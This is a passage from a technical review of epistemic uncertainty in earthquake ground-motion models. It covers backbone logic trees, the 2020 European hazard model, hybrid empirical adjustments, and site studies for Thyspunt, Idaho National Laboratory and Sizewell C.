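Douglas tried this for Georgia, Iran and Italy, using the log-likelihood score and all recordings within 300 km of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more. The spread fell most at moderate and long distances, where many recordings helped distinguish between the attenuation models. Close to the earthquake, however, σμ for Italy fell only from about 0.45 to 0.41. With a slope of 3, this lowers the mean design shaking from 36% to 29% above the median. The reduction is surprisingly small, given that Italy is one of the best-recorded countries in Europe.

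Douglas attributes this to the average difference between Italy and the backbone, which remains quite uncertain even with many recordings. The scoring method probably contributes too, because weights based on the average score do not concentrate further on the best-fitting branches as recordings accumulate. Suppose the update multiplies each default weight by 2 to the power −LLH, σ is 0.65, and an unlimited number of recordings agree exactly with the middle stress branch. Each outer branch would still keep 56% of its original weight relative to the middle branch, and the stress parameter's contribution to σμ would fall only from 0.43 to 0.35.

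A conventional Bayesian update would instead move nearly all the weight to the middle branch. With the earlier between-earthquake standard deviation of 0.35, the average of 20 earthquakes has a standard error of 0.08, so an outer branch 0.7 away would be about nine standard errors from the data. The stress branches would then show almost no spread, although the average would still be uncertain by 0.08. Fixed branches so far apart cannot represent a small remaining uncertainty, whatever their weights, so the analyst has to move them closer together. Douglas lists the updating procedure among the parts of the method that need more work.

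### Separating source strength from attenuation

The 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model, the successor to the one from SHARE, adopted Douglas's framework but derived the branches from a regression. Its backbone for shallow earthquakes is a new model by Kotha and others, which they fitted to 16,344 recordings of 786 earthquakes. In simplified form, the equation is

ln Y = f(M, R) + L + (c + C)(R − 30)/100 + B + S + W

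Here f gives the average effect of magnitude M and distance R in kilometres, and c is the average anelastic attenuation. L is a source term for the region where the earthquake occurred. C adjusts the attenuation for the region where the instrument stands. B belongs to the individual earthquake, S to the individual site, and W is the remaining scatter. (The full equation also allows for the earthquake's depth.)

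L raises or lowers the shaking by the same proportion at every distance. C has no effect at 30 km and a larger effect further away. For example, a C of −0.3 would make a region's shaking 26% weaker than average at 130 km.

The equation has far more unknowns than a traditional ground-motion model, and some regions have very few recordings. Kotha and others therefore used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates f and c once for the whole dataset and treats L, C, B and S as samples from normal distributions with a mean of zero. The regression estimates the standard deviation of each distribution and a value of L or C for each region with enough data.

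Earthquakes in the same region share a value of L, but each has its own B. One strong earthquake could therefore mean either an energetic region or an unusual event, and the regression divides the difference between the two. If n well-recorded earthquakes in a region average a difference of D from the prediction, the estimate of L is approximately

L = D × τ_L² / (τ_L² + τ_B²/n)

where τ_L and τ_B are the standard deviations of L and B. With invented values of 0.4 for τ_L, 0.35 for τ_B and 0.5 for D, the estimate is 0.28 from one earthquake and 0.46 from ten. A region with no earthquakes in the database gets an estimate of zero and keeps the full uncertainty τ_L.

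The modellers used two maps, because the properties that control source strength may not follow the same boundaries as those that control attenuation. They obtained source terms for 54 of 119 tectonic zones and attenuation terms for 45 of 111 geological zones.

### From standard deviations to branches

The standard deviations of L and C across the zones set the spacing of the source and attenuation branches, respectively. At short periods, the standard deviation of L is similar to the σμ of 0.4 to 0.5 in many site studies, but it is lower for peak acceleration.

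The first version of the tree had three source branches and three attenuation branches, each set with Miller and Rice's weights of 0.167, 0.666 and 0.167. Its 84th and 95th percentile hazard curves were virtually identical, because the cumulative weight is only 0.833 after the middle source branch, so both percentiles fall on the high one. Weatherill and colleagues therefore changed to five source branches. They kept three for attenuation, which has a smaller effect on the hazard, so the final tree has 15 combined branches.

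Weatherill and colleagues dropped Douglas's third set of branches, for statistical error, because some of that error already contributes to the differences between regions and they wanted to avoid counting it twice. Instead, at each magnitude and distance, they used the larger of the statistical error and the source standard deviation. The statistical error is larger only for large earthquakes at short distances. If the two errors are largely independent, the combined uncertainty could be up to 41% greater than the larger one alone. The tree may then be too narrow for some of the large, close earthquakes that engineers worry about most.

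When every branch is scaled from one central model, a mistake in that model affects them all. In the original version of Kotha and others' model, short-period shaking close to the fault weakened too much at large magnitudes. They later reduced the problem by lowering, from 6.2 to 5.7, the magnitude at which the equation changes slope. The revised model still underpredicted a separate collection of near-fault recordings, although that collection includes earthquakes from other parts of the world and many unusual, pulse-like motions.

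### Narrower branches for recorded regions

Where they had enough data, the modellers moved the centre of the attenuation branches and narrowed their spread. They grouped zones with similar attenuation into five clusters and gave each cluster its own mean and standard deviation. For example, shaking weakens quickly with distance in much of Italy and central Greece, and slowly in the Pyrenees. For clusters with only a few zones, a Bayesian fit kept the standard deviation close to the value for the whole dataset.

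Weatherill and colleagues did not do the same for the source terms, because many zones had only a few earthquakes, and in others all the earthquakes came from a single sequence, which might not be typical of the zone. Central Italy therefore has the same source branches as a region with no recordings. They acknowledge that this may be too cautious for the best-recorded areas.

Their decision limits how much local data can improve the tree. Source strength is the dominant uncertainty in most of Europe, and attenuation affects the spread of the hazard mainly where the important earthquakes are more than 100 km away, so at most sites local recordings shift or narrow only the less important branches. Douglas found a similar result for Italy, where σμ hardly fell close to the earthquake.

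Computing time also constrained the design. Letting attenuation vary independently in the five clusters and the default region, with nine branches for each, would have given 9⁶ = 531,441 combinations. Weatherill and colleagues instead varied all the regions together, so that each branch used every region's own slow, central or fast version. This reduced the number of combinations to nine and left computing time for the extra source branches. The disadvantage is that it correlates the regions artificially, so the tree contains no branch in which attenuation is unexpectedly fast in Italy and unexpectedly slow in Greece.

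### Stable regions and subduction zones

The modellers did not think recordings from southern Europe were a suitable guide for the Baltic region, which lies on a craton, an old, cold and thick part of the continental crust. Maps of heat flow, crustal thickness and other properties show that the region differs clearly from the rest of Europe and resembles central and eastern North America.

They therefore fitted a single equation to the predictions of 21 North American models, mostly from NGA-East. They used the scatter among those models to set the spread of five branches, and split each branch into three to cover the uncertain amplification between very hard rock and ordinary rock. These branches have a combined weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to four branches from the ordinary shallow tree, with average or high source strength and average or slow attenuation, in case the craton is less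 unusual than it seems.

The width of the backbone in this region again comes from a suite of models. The backbone also uses the US amplification models, so the bias that later recordings revealed in the eastern United States could affect the Baltic results too. There is little evidence even for the 0.8, which came from log-likelihood scores for small Finnish earthquakes. Those scores provide little information about the larger earthquakes that matter for design.

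Europe's subduction zones had more recordings, but most came from earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 5.5, and only a couple of well-recorded events exceeded magnitude 6. Weatherill and colleagues compared several candidate models with the recordings, using a score that accounts for correlation between recordings of the same earthquake. They chose an existing global model as the backbone and refitted its anelastic attenuation to the European data. Three attenuation branches, with Miller and Rice's weights, change the logarithm of shaking by −0.0015, 0 or +0.0015 per kilometre, so the outer branches differ from the central one by 0.15 at 100 km.

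Five more branches cover the stress parameter, based on differences between subduction zones around the world. For earthquakes on the boundary between the two plates, an earlier study had proposed a range of ±0.3. The modellers treated 0.3 as 1.65 standard deviations, which gives a standard deviation of 0.18. Combining this with the attenuation branches gives a σμ of only about 0.20 at 100 km.

This is less than half the σμ of Douglas's tree for shallow earthquakes, although Europe has far fewer recordings of large subduction earthquakes. It is also well below the 0.69 that Douglas found among published models for the largest subduction events. Even if 0.69 is too high, the low value is hard to reconcile with the principle that uncertainty should be greatest where data are scarcest. A backbone tree's σμ can still be too small if the modellers calibrate it to a narrow set of differences.

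### Do unrecorded regions differ more than recorded ones?

Outside the craton, the 2020 model treats a shallow region without recordings as another sample from the same distribution as the recorded regions. Weatherill and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat strong". Douglas's tree has the same weakness. Most well-recorded regions have many earthquakes, so the differences among them may understate how unusual a tectonically stable region could be.

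If the assumption is wrong, both the centre and the width of the tree may be wrong. Suppose that stable regions shake 35% harder on average than active ones, a difference of 0.3 in natural logarithms, and that stable regions vary with a standard deviation of 0.43. The centre of a tree calibrated to active regions would then typically be wrong by √(0.43² + 0.3²) = 0.52 for a stable region. On a hazard curve with a slope of 3, the average difference alone would make the true rate of exceedance about 2.5 times the calculated one.

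The choice has already affected the maps. SHARE had given North American shield models 40% of the weight across most of northern Europe. The 2020 model dropped them everywhere except the craton, which notably reduced the mean and median hazard. It kept branches for high source strength and slow attenuation, but these have less weight than the shield models did, and branches for low source strength and fast attenuation balance them. Recent national models for France and Germany have moved in a similar direction. This could reflect better knowledge or another assumption that modellers share.

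A few regions allow a partial test of the assumption, because their recordings were not in the database used to build the model and the modellers examined them afterwards. In the 109 recordings from southern Iceland, average shaking matched a branch 1.732 standard deviations below the centre at short periods and one 1.732 standard deviations above it at periods of 2 seconds and longer. If the assumption held, only about one region in twelve would be that far from the centre at a given period.

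At each period, Iceland's shaking was within the tree's range but close to its edge. No branch matched it across all periods, however, because each branch is the same number of standard deviations from the centre at every period, so none is low at short periods and high at long ones. Weatherill and colleagues gave Iceland its own source term. Iceland sits on a mid-ocean ridge and has many volcanoes, so it is a severe test for a model based mainly on southern Europe.

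In Portugal, short-period shaking in 42 recordings fell towards the upper end of the default tree's range. The slow-attenuation branches came closer but still predicted too little shaking, while the craton tree predicted slightly too much. All but one of the recordings came from more than 100 km away, so they provide little evidence about shaking near a Portuguese fault. Weatherill and colleagues used the slow-attenuation branches and suggested that national studies also consider the craton tree.

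In France, new recordings confirmed that shaking weakens slowly with distance in the Pyrenees, and a separate study found low absorption of wave energy in other areas of old rock. The modellers then applied the slow-attenuation branches to similarly old rock from Portugal to the British Isles and western Scandinavia, relying in most places on the rock's age instead of local recordings. They accept that this changed their original assumption and say they do not know whether it was right.

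These cases do not show how often the assumption fails, because local experts had already identified the regions as possible exceptions. They support the width of the tree more than its centre. The Icelandic and Portuguese averages were broadly within the default range, but there and in the Pyrenees the shaking differed from the default in a consistent way that the geology partly explains. An analyst who knows that a region has old, cold rock therefore has reason to move the centre of the tree before any large earthquake occurs there. Weatherill and colleagues look to recordings of small earthquakes for better evidence of how far to move it.

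## Adjusting one model to the earthquakes and rock of a new region

Scaling a backbone by a factor of two allows for all the ways a region's shaking might differ from the average, but it doesn't separate them. At a site important enough for a detailed study, analysts can often learn something about the local earthquakes and rock and adjust the backbone to match them. Each group of branches then covers the uncertainty in one physical property, such as how much high-frequency energy the local earthquakes radiate. Analysts call the region that supplied the model's data the host and the region around the site the target.

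### The hybrid empirical method

These adjustments grew out of the hybrid empirical method, which dates from the early 1980s. Campbell (2008), in *Hybrid Empirical Ground Motion Model*, applies a version whose mathematics Campbell had set out in full in 2003. The method suits regions such as eastern North America, which have many recordings of small earthquakes but few of strong shaking. Recordings of weak shaking can show how the region's earthquakes radiate energy and how its rock absorbs it. Computer simulations can then use this information to predict strong shaking, but their absolute values may be wrong, particularly close to a large rupture. Campbell therefore uses simulations only for the ratio between two regions:

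Y(target) = Y(host) × S(target) / S(host)

Y(host) is the prediction of a model fitted to the host region's recordings. S(target) and S(host) are simulated motions for the same magnitude and distance. If the host model predicts 0.20 g, and the simulations give 0.36 g for the target and 0.30 g for the host, the estimate for the target is 0.20 × 0.36 / 0.30 = 0.24 g. An error that raises both simulations by the same proportion cancels out.

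Campbell used western North America as the host and eastern North America as the target. Campbell applied the ratio only at distances up to 70 km, because models fitted to western recordings become less reliable beyond about 100 km. At greater distances, Campbell used the eastern simulations directly. Two of the seven eastern models that the USGS chose for its 2007 update came from the hybrid method.

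The method alone does not widen a suite of models whose predictions are too similar. *Ground-motion prediction equations for central and eastern north America* applies it to all five NGA-West2 models. Multiplying five similar predictions by the same ratio leaves their logarithmic spread unchanged. To represent the uncertainty in the ratio, the analyst has to add branches for the physical properties that determine it.

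### The stress parameter, Q and kappa

A simulation of this kind starts from the Fourier amplitude spectrum, which gives the strength of the shaking at each frequency. Campbell used the stochastic method, which builds the spectrum from a few physical properties, treats the motion as random noise with that spectrum, and calculates how an oscillator would respond. For an earthquake represented as a single point, the energy leaving the source has the spectrum

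E(f) ∝ M₀f² / [1 + (f/f_c)²], with f_c ∝ (Δσ/M₀)^(1/3)

Here f is frequency and M₀ is the seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size that grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude. Δσ is the stress parameter, in bars (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure). The spectrum changes shape at the corner frequency f_c. The amplitude depends only on the moment well below f_c and is proportional to M₀^(1/3) Δσ^(2/3) well above it. Doubling the stress parameter therefore raises high-frequency shaking by 59% and leaves low-frequency shaking unchanged.

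As the waves travel a distance R at speed c, the rock absorbs some of their energy, which multiplies their amplitude by exp[−πfR/(Qc)]. A high Q means little loss. The rock near the surface at the site also removes high-frequency energy, regardless of the distance to the earthquake. This loss multiplies the amplitude by exp(−πκf), where κ (kappa) is measured in seconds. The waves also weaken as they spread out, an effect called geometrical spreading.

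The table shows the values Campbell used and how each difference changes the Fourier amplitude at 10 Hz, for an earthquake large enough that its corner frequency is well below 10 Hz. The effect of Q is calculated with an assumed wave speed of 3.5 km/s.

| Property | Western North America | Eastern North America | Eastern amplitude at 10 Hz, relative to western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress parameter | 100 bars | 280 bars | × 2.0 |
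| Q at 10 Hz | 507 | 1,866 | × 1.1 at 10 km, × 3.6 at 100 km |
| Kappa | 0.04 s | 0.005 s | × 3.0 |
| Spreading near the source | 1/R | 1/R^1.3 | × 0.5 at 10 km |

Each effect varies differently with frequency. At 1 Hz, the difference in kappa raises the eastern amplitude by only 12%. Spectral acceleration changes less simply than these Fourier amplitudes, because an oscillator also responds to waves at frequencies other than its natural frequency.

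### How the ratio can go wrong

The stress parameter depends partly on the method used to estimate it. Atkinson and Boore had inferred a median of 140 bars from eight eastern earthquakes, using simulations that represent the rupture as an extended area. Campbell found that simulations from a single point needed about 280 bars to match the same results. The stress parameters for both regions therefore need to come from the same kind of simulation. Using 140 bars for the east and 100 bars for the west in a point simulation would have raised high-frequency shaking by 25% instead of doubling it.

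The steeper rate of geometrical spreading in the east also caused a problem. At 10 km, it halves the amplitude relative to the western rate, which cancels the effect of the higher stress parameter. With these values, Campbell found that shaking close to an eastern earthquake could be similar to, or weaker than, shaking close to a western one. This appears to contradict reports of felt shaking and damage in the two regions. Some studies have since suggested that 1/R^1.3 might also suit the west, which would remove the difference in spreading from the ratio.

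The adjusted model also keeps the host model's treatment of large earthquakes. Western recordings show that shaking near the fault levels off as magnitude increases, but nobody fully understands why, so seismologists cannot be sure that the same happens in the older, colder crust of the east. Campbell considers it a reasonable hypothesis that it does, but also a significant source of epistemic uncertainty. Ratios from point-source simulations do little to settle the question because a point source does not represent a rupture that extends for several tens of kilometres.

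### Thirty-six models for Thyspunt

The power company Eskom prefers Thyspunt, on the coast of South Africa's Eastern Cape, as the site for a new nuclear plant, according to NEI Magazine. *A SSHAC Level 3 Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2015) describes the site's hazard study, the first Level 3 study outside North America under the four-level SSHAC process.

South Africa had no recordings of strong shaking. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2014), in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization*, describe a variant of the hybrid method used there. The team started from three models, two from the 2008 NGA project and one based on Turkish recordings, and adjusted them to rock with a shear-wave speed of 3,000 m/s. The host rock was much softer, with an average shear-wave speed of 618 m/s in the top 30 metres.

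Waves grow as they pass from hard rock into softer rock. The harder target rock therefore lowered the predictions at frequencies below about 7 Hz. At higher frequencies, the much lower kappa of hard rock outweighed this effect and raised the predictions.

The three host models had kappas of 0.037 to 0.040 seconds, and the team used three possible kappas for the target. It inferred 0.0030 seconds from recordings of weak shaking on similar South African rock, which showed no effect of kappa up to 40 Hz, the highest usable frequency. It took 0.0050 seconds from hard rock elsewhere in the world, and got 0.0011 seconds by assuming that kappa had no effect up to 100 Hz. At 10 Hz, reducing kappa from 0.037 to 0.0030 seconds multiplies the Fourier amplitude by 2.9, while the amplitudes for the lowest and highest target kappas differ by only 13%. At 30 Hz, those two amplitudes differ by 44%.

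Kappa may also explain much of the uncertainty at short periods in other site studies. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe a 2024 review of 33 studies in which the ratio of mean to median shaking was higher at periods around 0.1 seconds, probably because of kappa.

Combining three models with three kappa values gave nine equations. Applying four scaling factors to each equation, for other differences between the host and target regions, gave 36. Douglas describes this scaling as an allowance for uncertainty in the stress parameter.

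The kappa branches in the Thyspunt logic tree represent uncertainty in the host and target rock profiles and the host kappas, as well as in the target kappa. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues explain that the team chose a range of target kappas wide enough to cover all these uncertainties, because giving each its own branches would have made the tree cumbersome. The team also calculated the adjustments for a single earthquake, of magnitude 5.75 at 10 km. It considered this choice conservative because tests showed that most larger or more distant earthquakes would have had smaller adjustment factors.

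### From applicable models to adaptable ones

The Thyspunt team still had to choose three models before adjusting them. The usual selection criteria, such as those in *Criteria for Selecting and Adjusting Ground-Motion Models for Specific Target Regions*, favour models that already seem applicable to the target region. Bommer and Stafford (2020), in *Selecting ground-motion models for site-specific PSHA*, instead recommend choosing models that are easy to adjust, a property they call adaptability. They expect that, outside a few regions with abundant recordings, hardly any model will match the target's earthquakes, rock and site conditions, so the analyst will have to adjust whichever model they choose.

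A simpler alternative is to multiply the model's predictions by the average ratio of recorded to predicted shaking in the region. Bommer and Stafford doubt that this gives reliable corrections for the source unless the recordings cover a wide range of magnitudes. In the source formula, for example, a magnitude 4 earthquake has a corner frequency well above 1 Hz, so its shaking at 1 Hz hardly depends on the stress parameter. A correction based on such earthquakes would miss a difference in the stress parameter that matters at magnitude 7.

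An adaptable model has separate terms for the source, the path and the site, so an analyst can change one without affecting the others. Its predictions must also change with magnitude and distance roughly as seismological theory says they should. Bommer and Stafford identified Chiou and Youngs' 2014 model as the most adaptable for shallow earthquakes. The shape of its magnitude term follows the theory, and an analyst can alter its anelastic attenuation term, γR, by changing the single coefficient γ.

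The third requirement is a reliable set of host properties to adjust from. A model based on data from California, Taiwan and other places has no single host region, so Al Atik, Stafford and others derived these properties from the model itself. They searched for the rock profile, kappa, stress parameter and Q with which simulations best reproduce the model's predictions. These properties need not describe any real place, but they are consistent with the equation that the ratio will adjust.

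### The Idaho tree

Boore and colleagues use the Idaho National Laboratory to show how to build a whole logic tree from such adjustments. The laboratory, which has several nuclear facilities, lies in a part of the western United States where the crust is stretching and earthquakes occur on normal faults. They use Chiou and Youngs' model as the only backbone.

| Adjustment | Branches | Weights |
|---|---|---|
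| Long-period shaking | Unchanged, or raised towards three other NGA-West2 models | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Normal faulting | None, half or all of the model's normal-fault term | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Stress parameter | Five values | 0.101, 0.244, 0.309, 0.244, 0.101 |
| Anelastic attenuation | Five values | 0.101, 0.244, 0.309, 0.244, 0.101 |

Taking one branch from each row gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 150 combinations. The five weights in each of the last two rows come from Miller and Rice's approximation to a continuous distribution.

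The adjustments for long periods and normal faulting account for doubts about the backbone itself, not differences between regions. The second long-period branch largely undoes the correction that lowered Chiou and Youngs' long-period predictions. For earthquakes up to magnitude 7 at distances beyond about 20 km, it raises the predicted shaking by 25% at a period of 5 seconds and doubles it at 10 seconds. It has no effect below 2 seconds, so the 150 combinations give only 75 different predictions at those periods.

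The model's normal-fault term is based on only eight earthquakes. Most models predict weaker shaking from normal faults than from strike-slip faults, where the two sides slide past each other horizontally. In Greece, which has far more recordings of normal faulting, peak acceleration is about 20% lower for normal faults than for strike-slip faults. A few models for stretching regions predict no difference, and Boore and colleagues gave that possibility the smallest weight. If the full term reduced shaking by 20%, the three branches would have a σμ of 0.08.

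### Estimating the stress parameter

Boore and colleagues estimated the target's properties from Fourier spectra of earthquakes recorded around the laboratory between 2013 and 2020. They first removed the estimated amplification at each instrument. Seven sites had measured rock profiles, and for each remaining site they used the amplification of whichever of the seven it most resembled on a Sammon's map.

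The stress parameter, Q and kappa can compensate for one another. Weak high-frequency shaking in a recording could mean a low stress parameter, strong absorption along the path (low Q) or a high kappa. Boore and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by estimating the properties in stages. They first estimated all three together, then fixed kappa at each site and refitted the other two, and finally fixed Q and estimated a stress parameter for each earthquake.

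The stress parameters estimated for individual earthquakes varied widely. In the host model, the stress parameter rises with magnitude up to 5.0 and is constant above that, and Boore and colleagues assumed the same pattern in Idaho. They simulated 4,000 sets of stress parameters consistent with the errors in the individual estimates, fitted the pattern to each set, and averaged the results into one distribution for earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above. The five values that represent this distribution range from 56 to 131 bars.

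### From bars to a change in magnitude scaling

In Chiou and Youngs' model, the logarithm of shaking rises with magnitude along two nearly straight lines, a steep one for small earthquakes and a gentler one for large ones, which meet at a hinge magnitude, c_M. A higher stress parameter strengthens the shaking from earthquakes well above the hinge but has no effect well below it, where the corner frequency is higher than the frequency of interest. An analyst can therefore represent a new stress parameter by extending or shortening the steep line, which moves the hinge and raises or lowers the gentle line beyond it.

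For Fourier spectra, the source formula puts the hinge at (2/3) log₁₀ Δσ plus a constant that depends on frequency. Changing from the host value Δσ₁ to the target value Δσ₂ moves it by

(2/3) log₁₀(Δσ₂/Δσ₁)

The model predicts spectral acceleration, however, for which the two lines differ less in slope. At 0.1 seconds, their slopes differ by 0.90 per unit of magnitude, against 2.30 for Fourier spectra. The same movement of the hinge would therefore have too little effect on large earthquakes. Boore and colleagues correct for this with a factor χ:

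Δc_M = χ × (2/3) log₁₀(Δσ₂/Δσ₁)

At 0.1 seconds, χ is 2.65 if the stress parameter falls and 2.84 if it rises. At 10 seconds, where the slopes are closer to those of Fourier spectra, χ is about 1.3.

For the middle branch, the stress parameter falls from 99.4 to 86.1 bars, a ratio of 0.87. The Fourier hinge moves by −0.042, and multiplying by 2.65 gives −0.110. Multiplying this by the slope difference of 0.90 lowers the logarithm of shaking from large earthquakes by 0.10, so the branch's predicted shaking is 0.91 times the original. The last column below gives the results for all five branches.

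| Weight | Host, bars | Target, bars | Target / host | Δc_M at 0.1 s | Shaking from large earthquakes, relative to backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 94.0 | 56.4 | 0.60 | −0.391 | 0.70 |
| 0.244 | 96.9 | 71.4 | 0.74 | −0.234 | 0.81 |
| 0.309 | 99.4 | 86.1 | 0.87 | −0.110 | 0.91 |
| 0.244 | 101.9 | 103.8 | 1.02 | 0.015 | 1.01 |
| 0.101 | 105.1 | 131.4 | 1.25 | 0.183 | 1.18 |

For large earthquakes at this short period, the branches differ by almost constant factors, much like those of a scaled backbone. But with a stress parameter of 100 bars, the Fourier hinge rises from about magnitude 5.1 at a period of 1 second to about 7.1 at 10 seconds. The five branches therefore predict nearly the same 10-second motion for a magnitude 6 earthquake.

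This convergence is a kind of pinching, but it has a physical cause, whereas the curves of two unrelated models may cross by chance. It still leaves the tree with no spread from the source at periods where other aspects of the shaking may be uncertain. The long-period branches add the missing spread at 10 seconds, but not for a moderate earthquake at 1 or 2 seconds, where the stress branches have also started to converge.

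### Pairing the host and target values

The host's stress parameter is also uncertain, though much less so than the target's. Each row of the table pairs values from the same position in the two distributions, so the highest target value goes with the highest host value. The resulting ratios of target to host run from 0.60 to 1.25. Dividing the highest target value by the lowest host value, and the lowest target value by the highest host value, would widen the range to 0.54 to 1.40.

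Pairing treats the two errors as perfectly correlated. Some correlation is plausible, because both estimates use the same geometrical spreading, and an error in it could bias both stress parameters in the same direction. But the estimates come from different earthquakes, so much of their error is probably independent. Even if the errors were fully independent, the crossed extremes would not deserve the same weights as the paired ones, because both errors would have to be extreme at once. Full independence would raise the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio from about 0.20 to 0.23. This increase is modest only because the host value is so well determined. If the host were as uncertain as the target, pairing would remove the uncertainty from the ratio altogether.

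### Adjusting the attenuation

Boore and colleagues adjusted only the anelastic attenuation for the path and did not change the geometrical spreading. Different combinations of the two can produce similar shaking at the distances that matter, and the available recordings were not enough to separate them.

They drew 1,000 sets of Q values for the host and the target, allowing for statistical errors and for correlations among the parameters that describe Q. For each set, they simulated the shaking in both regions and calculated

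Δγ = ln[S(target)/S(host)] / R

They averaged Δγ over distances from 30 to 100 km and added it to the model's coefficient γ. At a period of 0.1 seconds and magnitude 6, the middle branch has a Δγ of −0.0064 per kilometre, so shaking dies away faster in Idaho than in the host region. The adjustment lowers the predicted shaking by 6% at 10 km and by 47% at 100 km.

The five branches hardly differ. At 100 km, the outermost ones lower the shaking by 45% and 49%, and σμ is only about 0.02. The tree therefore makes a large correction with almost no uncertainty about its size. In the 2020 European model, the outer attenuation branches for subduction earthquakes differ from the central one by 0.0015 per kilometre, nearly four times as much as in Idaho. The Idaho range covers the statistical error in Q under one set of equations. It leaves out the possibility that the spreading rate, which is the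 same for both regions in the simulations, is wrong for Idaho.

### Small earthquakes far away

Most of the Idaho recordings came from earthquakes below magnitude 5 and more than 100 km away, but except at long periods, most of the hazard comes from earthquakes above magnitude 5 and within 100 km. Boore and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch leaves significant epistemic uncertainty in the adjustments.

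For attenuation, the problem involves how Q changes with magnitude. Simulations that treat an earthquake as a point need different Q values for large and small earthquakes to reproduce the host model, and the local recordings suggested that Q depends less on magnitude in Idaho. Boore and colleagues believe that the difference in Q between the regions is real for small earthquakes, because they had enough recordings to see it. They do not claim this for large earthquakes, for which Idaho has no such data. Yet the tree uses the adjustment for large earthquakes, and its branches are just as close together for them as for small ones.

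The stress parameter has a greater effect on nearby shaking. Its five branches have a σμ of 0.14 for large earthquakes at 0.1 seconds, a third of the 0.43 that Douglas allowed for the stress parameter in a part of Europe with no recordings. With a hazard curve slope of 3, a σμ of 0.14 raises the mean design shaking by 3%, compared with 32% for 0.43. Local data should reduce the uncertainty, but a reduction this large depends on assuming that the stress parameter stops rising at magnitude 5 in Idaho, as it does in the host model.

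If large Idaho earthquakes actually had a stress parameter of 172 bars, twice the middle value, their short-period shaking would be about 1.6 times what the middle branch predicts. The highest branch predicts only 1.3 times the middle branch's value. Nothing in the recordings makes 172 bars likely, but the branches reflect errors in fitting an assumed pattern. Recording small earthquakes for a few more years would narrow the range of the branches further without testing that pattern at magnitude 7.

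A logic tree with branches for physical parameters at least shows which parameters are uncertain. A seismologist who thinks large earthquakes might differ from small ones can widen the range of the stress branches and leave the others unchanged.

### A fifth node for the backbone's own error

Every adjustment so far starts from Chiou and Youngs' median, which has statistical error. Boore and colleagues propose a fifth set of branches, using Al Atik and Youngs' estimate of that error. The Idaho project adopted it, reasoning that uncertainty about the host's median remains when an analyst applies the model to another region. Al Atik and Youngs' three branches increase the tree from 150 to 450 combinations.

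Boore and colleagues recommend the values for strike-slip and reverse faults instead of the larger ones for normal faults. The larger values allow for the shortage of normal-fault recordings. The logic tree already has branches that cover this uncertainty, so using the larger values would count it twice.

Before adding this node, Boore and colleagues compared the tree's spread with the differences among the NGA-West2 models and found that the spread was equal or greater overall. They regard those differences as a possible but imperfect lower bound, because the differences tend to shrink at larger magnitudes, where recordings are scarcer. However, Gregor and colleagues found that the differences widen again at magnitude 8.

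At 0.1 seconds, the tree appears to clear this bound by only a little. Combining 0.14 for the stress parameter, the illustrative 0.08 for normal faulting and 0.02 for attenuation gives a σμ of about 0.17 at 100 km, compared with roughly 0.14 for five models spaced evenly over a factor of 1.5. A statistical error of 0.1 would raise the total to 0.19. Most of the site studies that Aldama-Bustos and Douglas collected had values between 0.3 and 0.6, but those values also include uncertainty about where and how often earthquakes occur, and some include the response of local ground.

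The Idaho tree predicts motion for a standard rock profile taken from the host, so it leaves out the site's own rock and soil. The project accounts for these separately by multiplying the predictions by the ratio of the amplification at the laboratory to that of the standard profile, and this ratio can have its own uncertainty. Boore and colleagues think suites of published models are now hard to justify for single sites, but they accept that their own procedure would be difficult to apply to a broad region or to a site with very few recordings. They also advise checking the finished tree's range and adding branches if it looks too narrow.

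## How the two approaches compare in practice

The hazard study for Sizewell C, the new nuclear plant in England, used a suite of published models for the hazard calculation and a backbone tree as a check. Both trees are for the same site, so any difference between them cannot be due to location, as it could be if the trees came from separate studies.

### Two trees for Sizewell C

The suite has 15 branches because Aldama-Bustos and colleagues adjusted each of its five published models to the rock beneath the site using three possible values of kappa (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 seconds). They based these values on data from a site about 70 km away with similar rock, other British recordings, and worldwide relationships between kappa and rock stiffness.

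The backbone tree has nine branches. It adjusts Chiou and Youngs' 2014 model to British conditions with the hybrid empirical method, using three stress parameters (50, 100 and 200 bars) and the same three kappas. By the source formula, raising the stress parameter from 50 to 200 bars multiplies high-frequency Fourier amplitudes by 2.5. Lowering kappa from 0.03 to 0.01 seconds multiplies the amplitude by 1.9 at 10 Hz but by only 1.06 at 1 Hz.

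The 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles of the two trees generally agreed well, with the main differences at around 100 km. The British simulations behind the backbone tree assume that shaking hardly weakens between 50 and 100 km, because waves reflecting off the base of the crust reinforce it. That assumption is based on small earthquakes, and Aldama-Bustos and colleagues question whether it holds above magnitude 6, where the rupture breaks through much of the crust. The suite's median agreed out to about 80 km with Chiou and Youngs' model adjusted only for the site's rock and the middle kappa.

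The team concluded that the suite had a suitable centre and body. The agreement between the two trees is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they share several components. Both use Chiou and Youngs' equation and the same kappa values, and the British simulation model that supplied the backbone's target properties is also one of the suite's five models. An error in any of these would affect both trees. The suite's other three models do not appear in the backbone, so the comparison still tests whether they shifted the suite's percentiles away from the backbone's.

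Aldama-Bustos and colleagues advise against using this backbone in a hazard calculation. It varies only two properties and represents the host region with simulations that other researchers had matched to two older American models.

### Pinching and working limits for σμ

When the team checked the suite for pinching, it found narrow bands. For a magnitude 5 earthquake at 30 km, for example, the suite's percentiles converged at a period of 0.2 seconds. The team judged that the bands were not narrow enough to reject the tree, but it needed some standard for how narrow a band could acceptably be.

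The lower limit on σμ comes from the NGA-West2 models. The differences among them, plus the minimum statistical error that Al Atik and Youngs recommend, give a value of about 0.2. These models are based on the best database available for active regions, so σμ should be no lower anywhere else. The upper limit comes from the 17 NGA-East models, whose σμ is about 0.4, rising to about 0.5 above magnitude 7. They cover a huge region with varied geology, so σμ should be lower for a smaller and more uniform area.

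With a hazard curve slope of 3, Toro's formula gives a mean design shaking 6% above the median when σμ is 0.2 and 27% above it when σμ is 0.4, so the choice of σμ matters to an engineer even within this range.

Neither limit is firm, because both leave out any errors their models share. Bommer adds that more than half the ground conditions in the NGA-West2 database were estimated rather than measured. Comparing a tree with the two numbers shows whether it resembles other recent trees.

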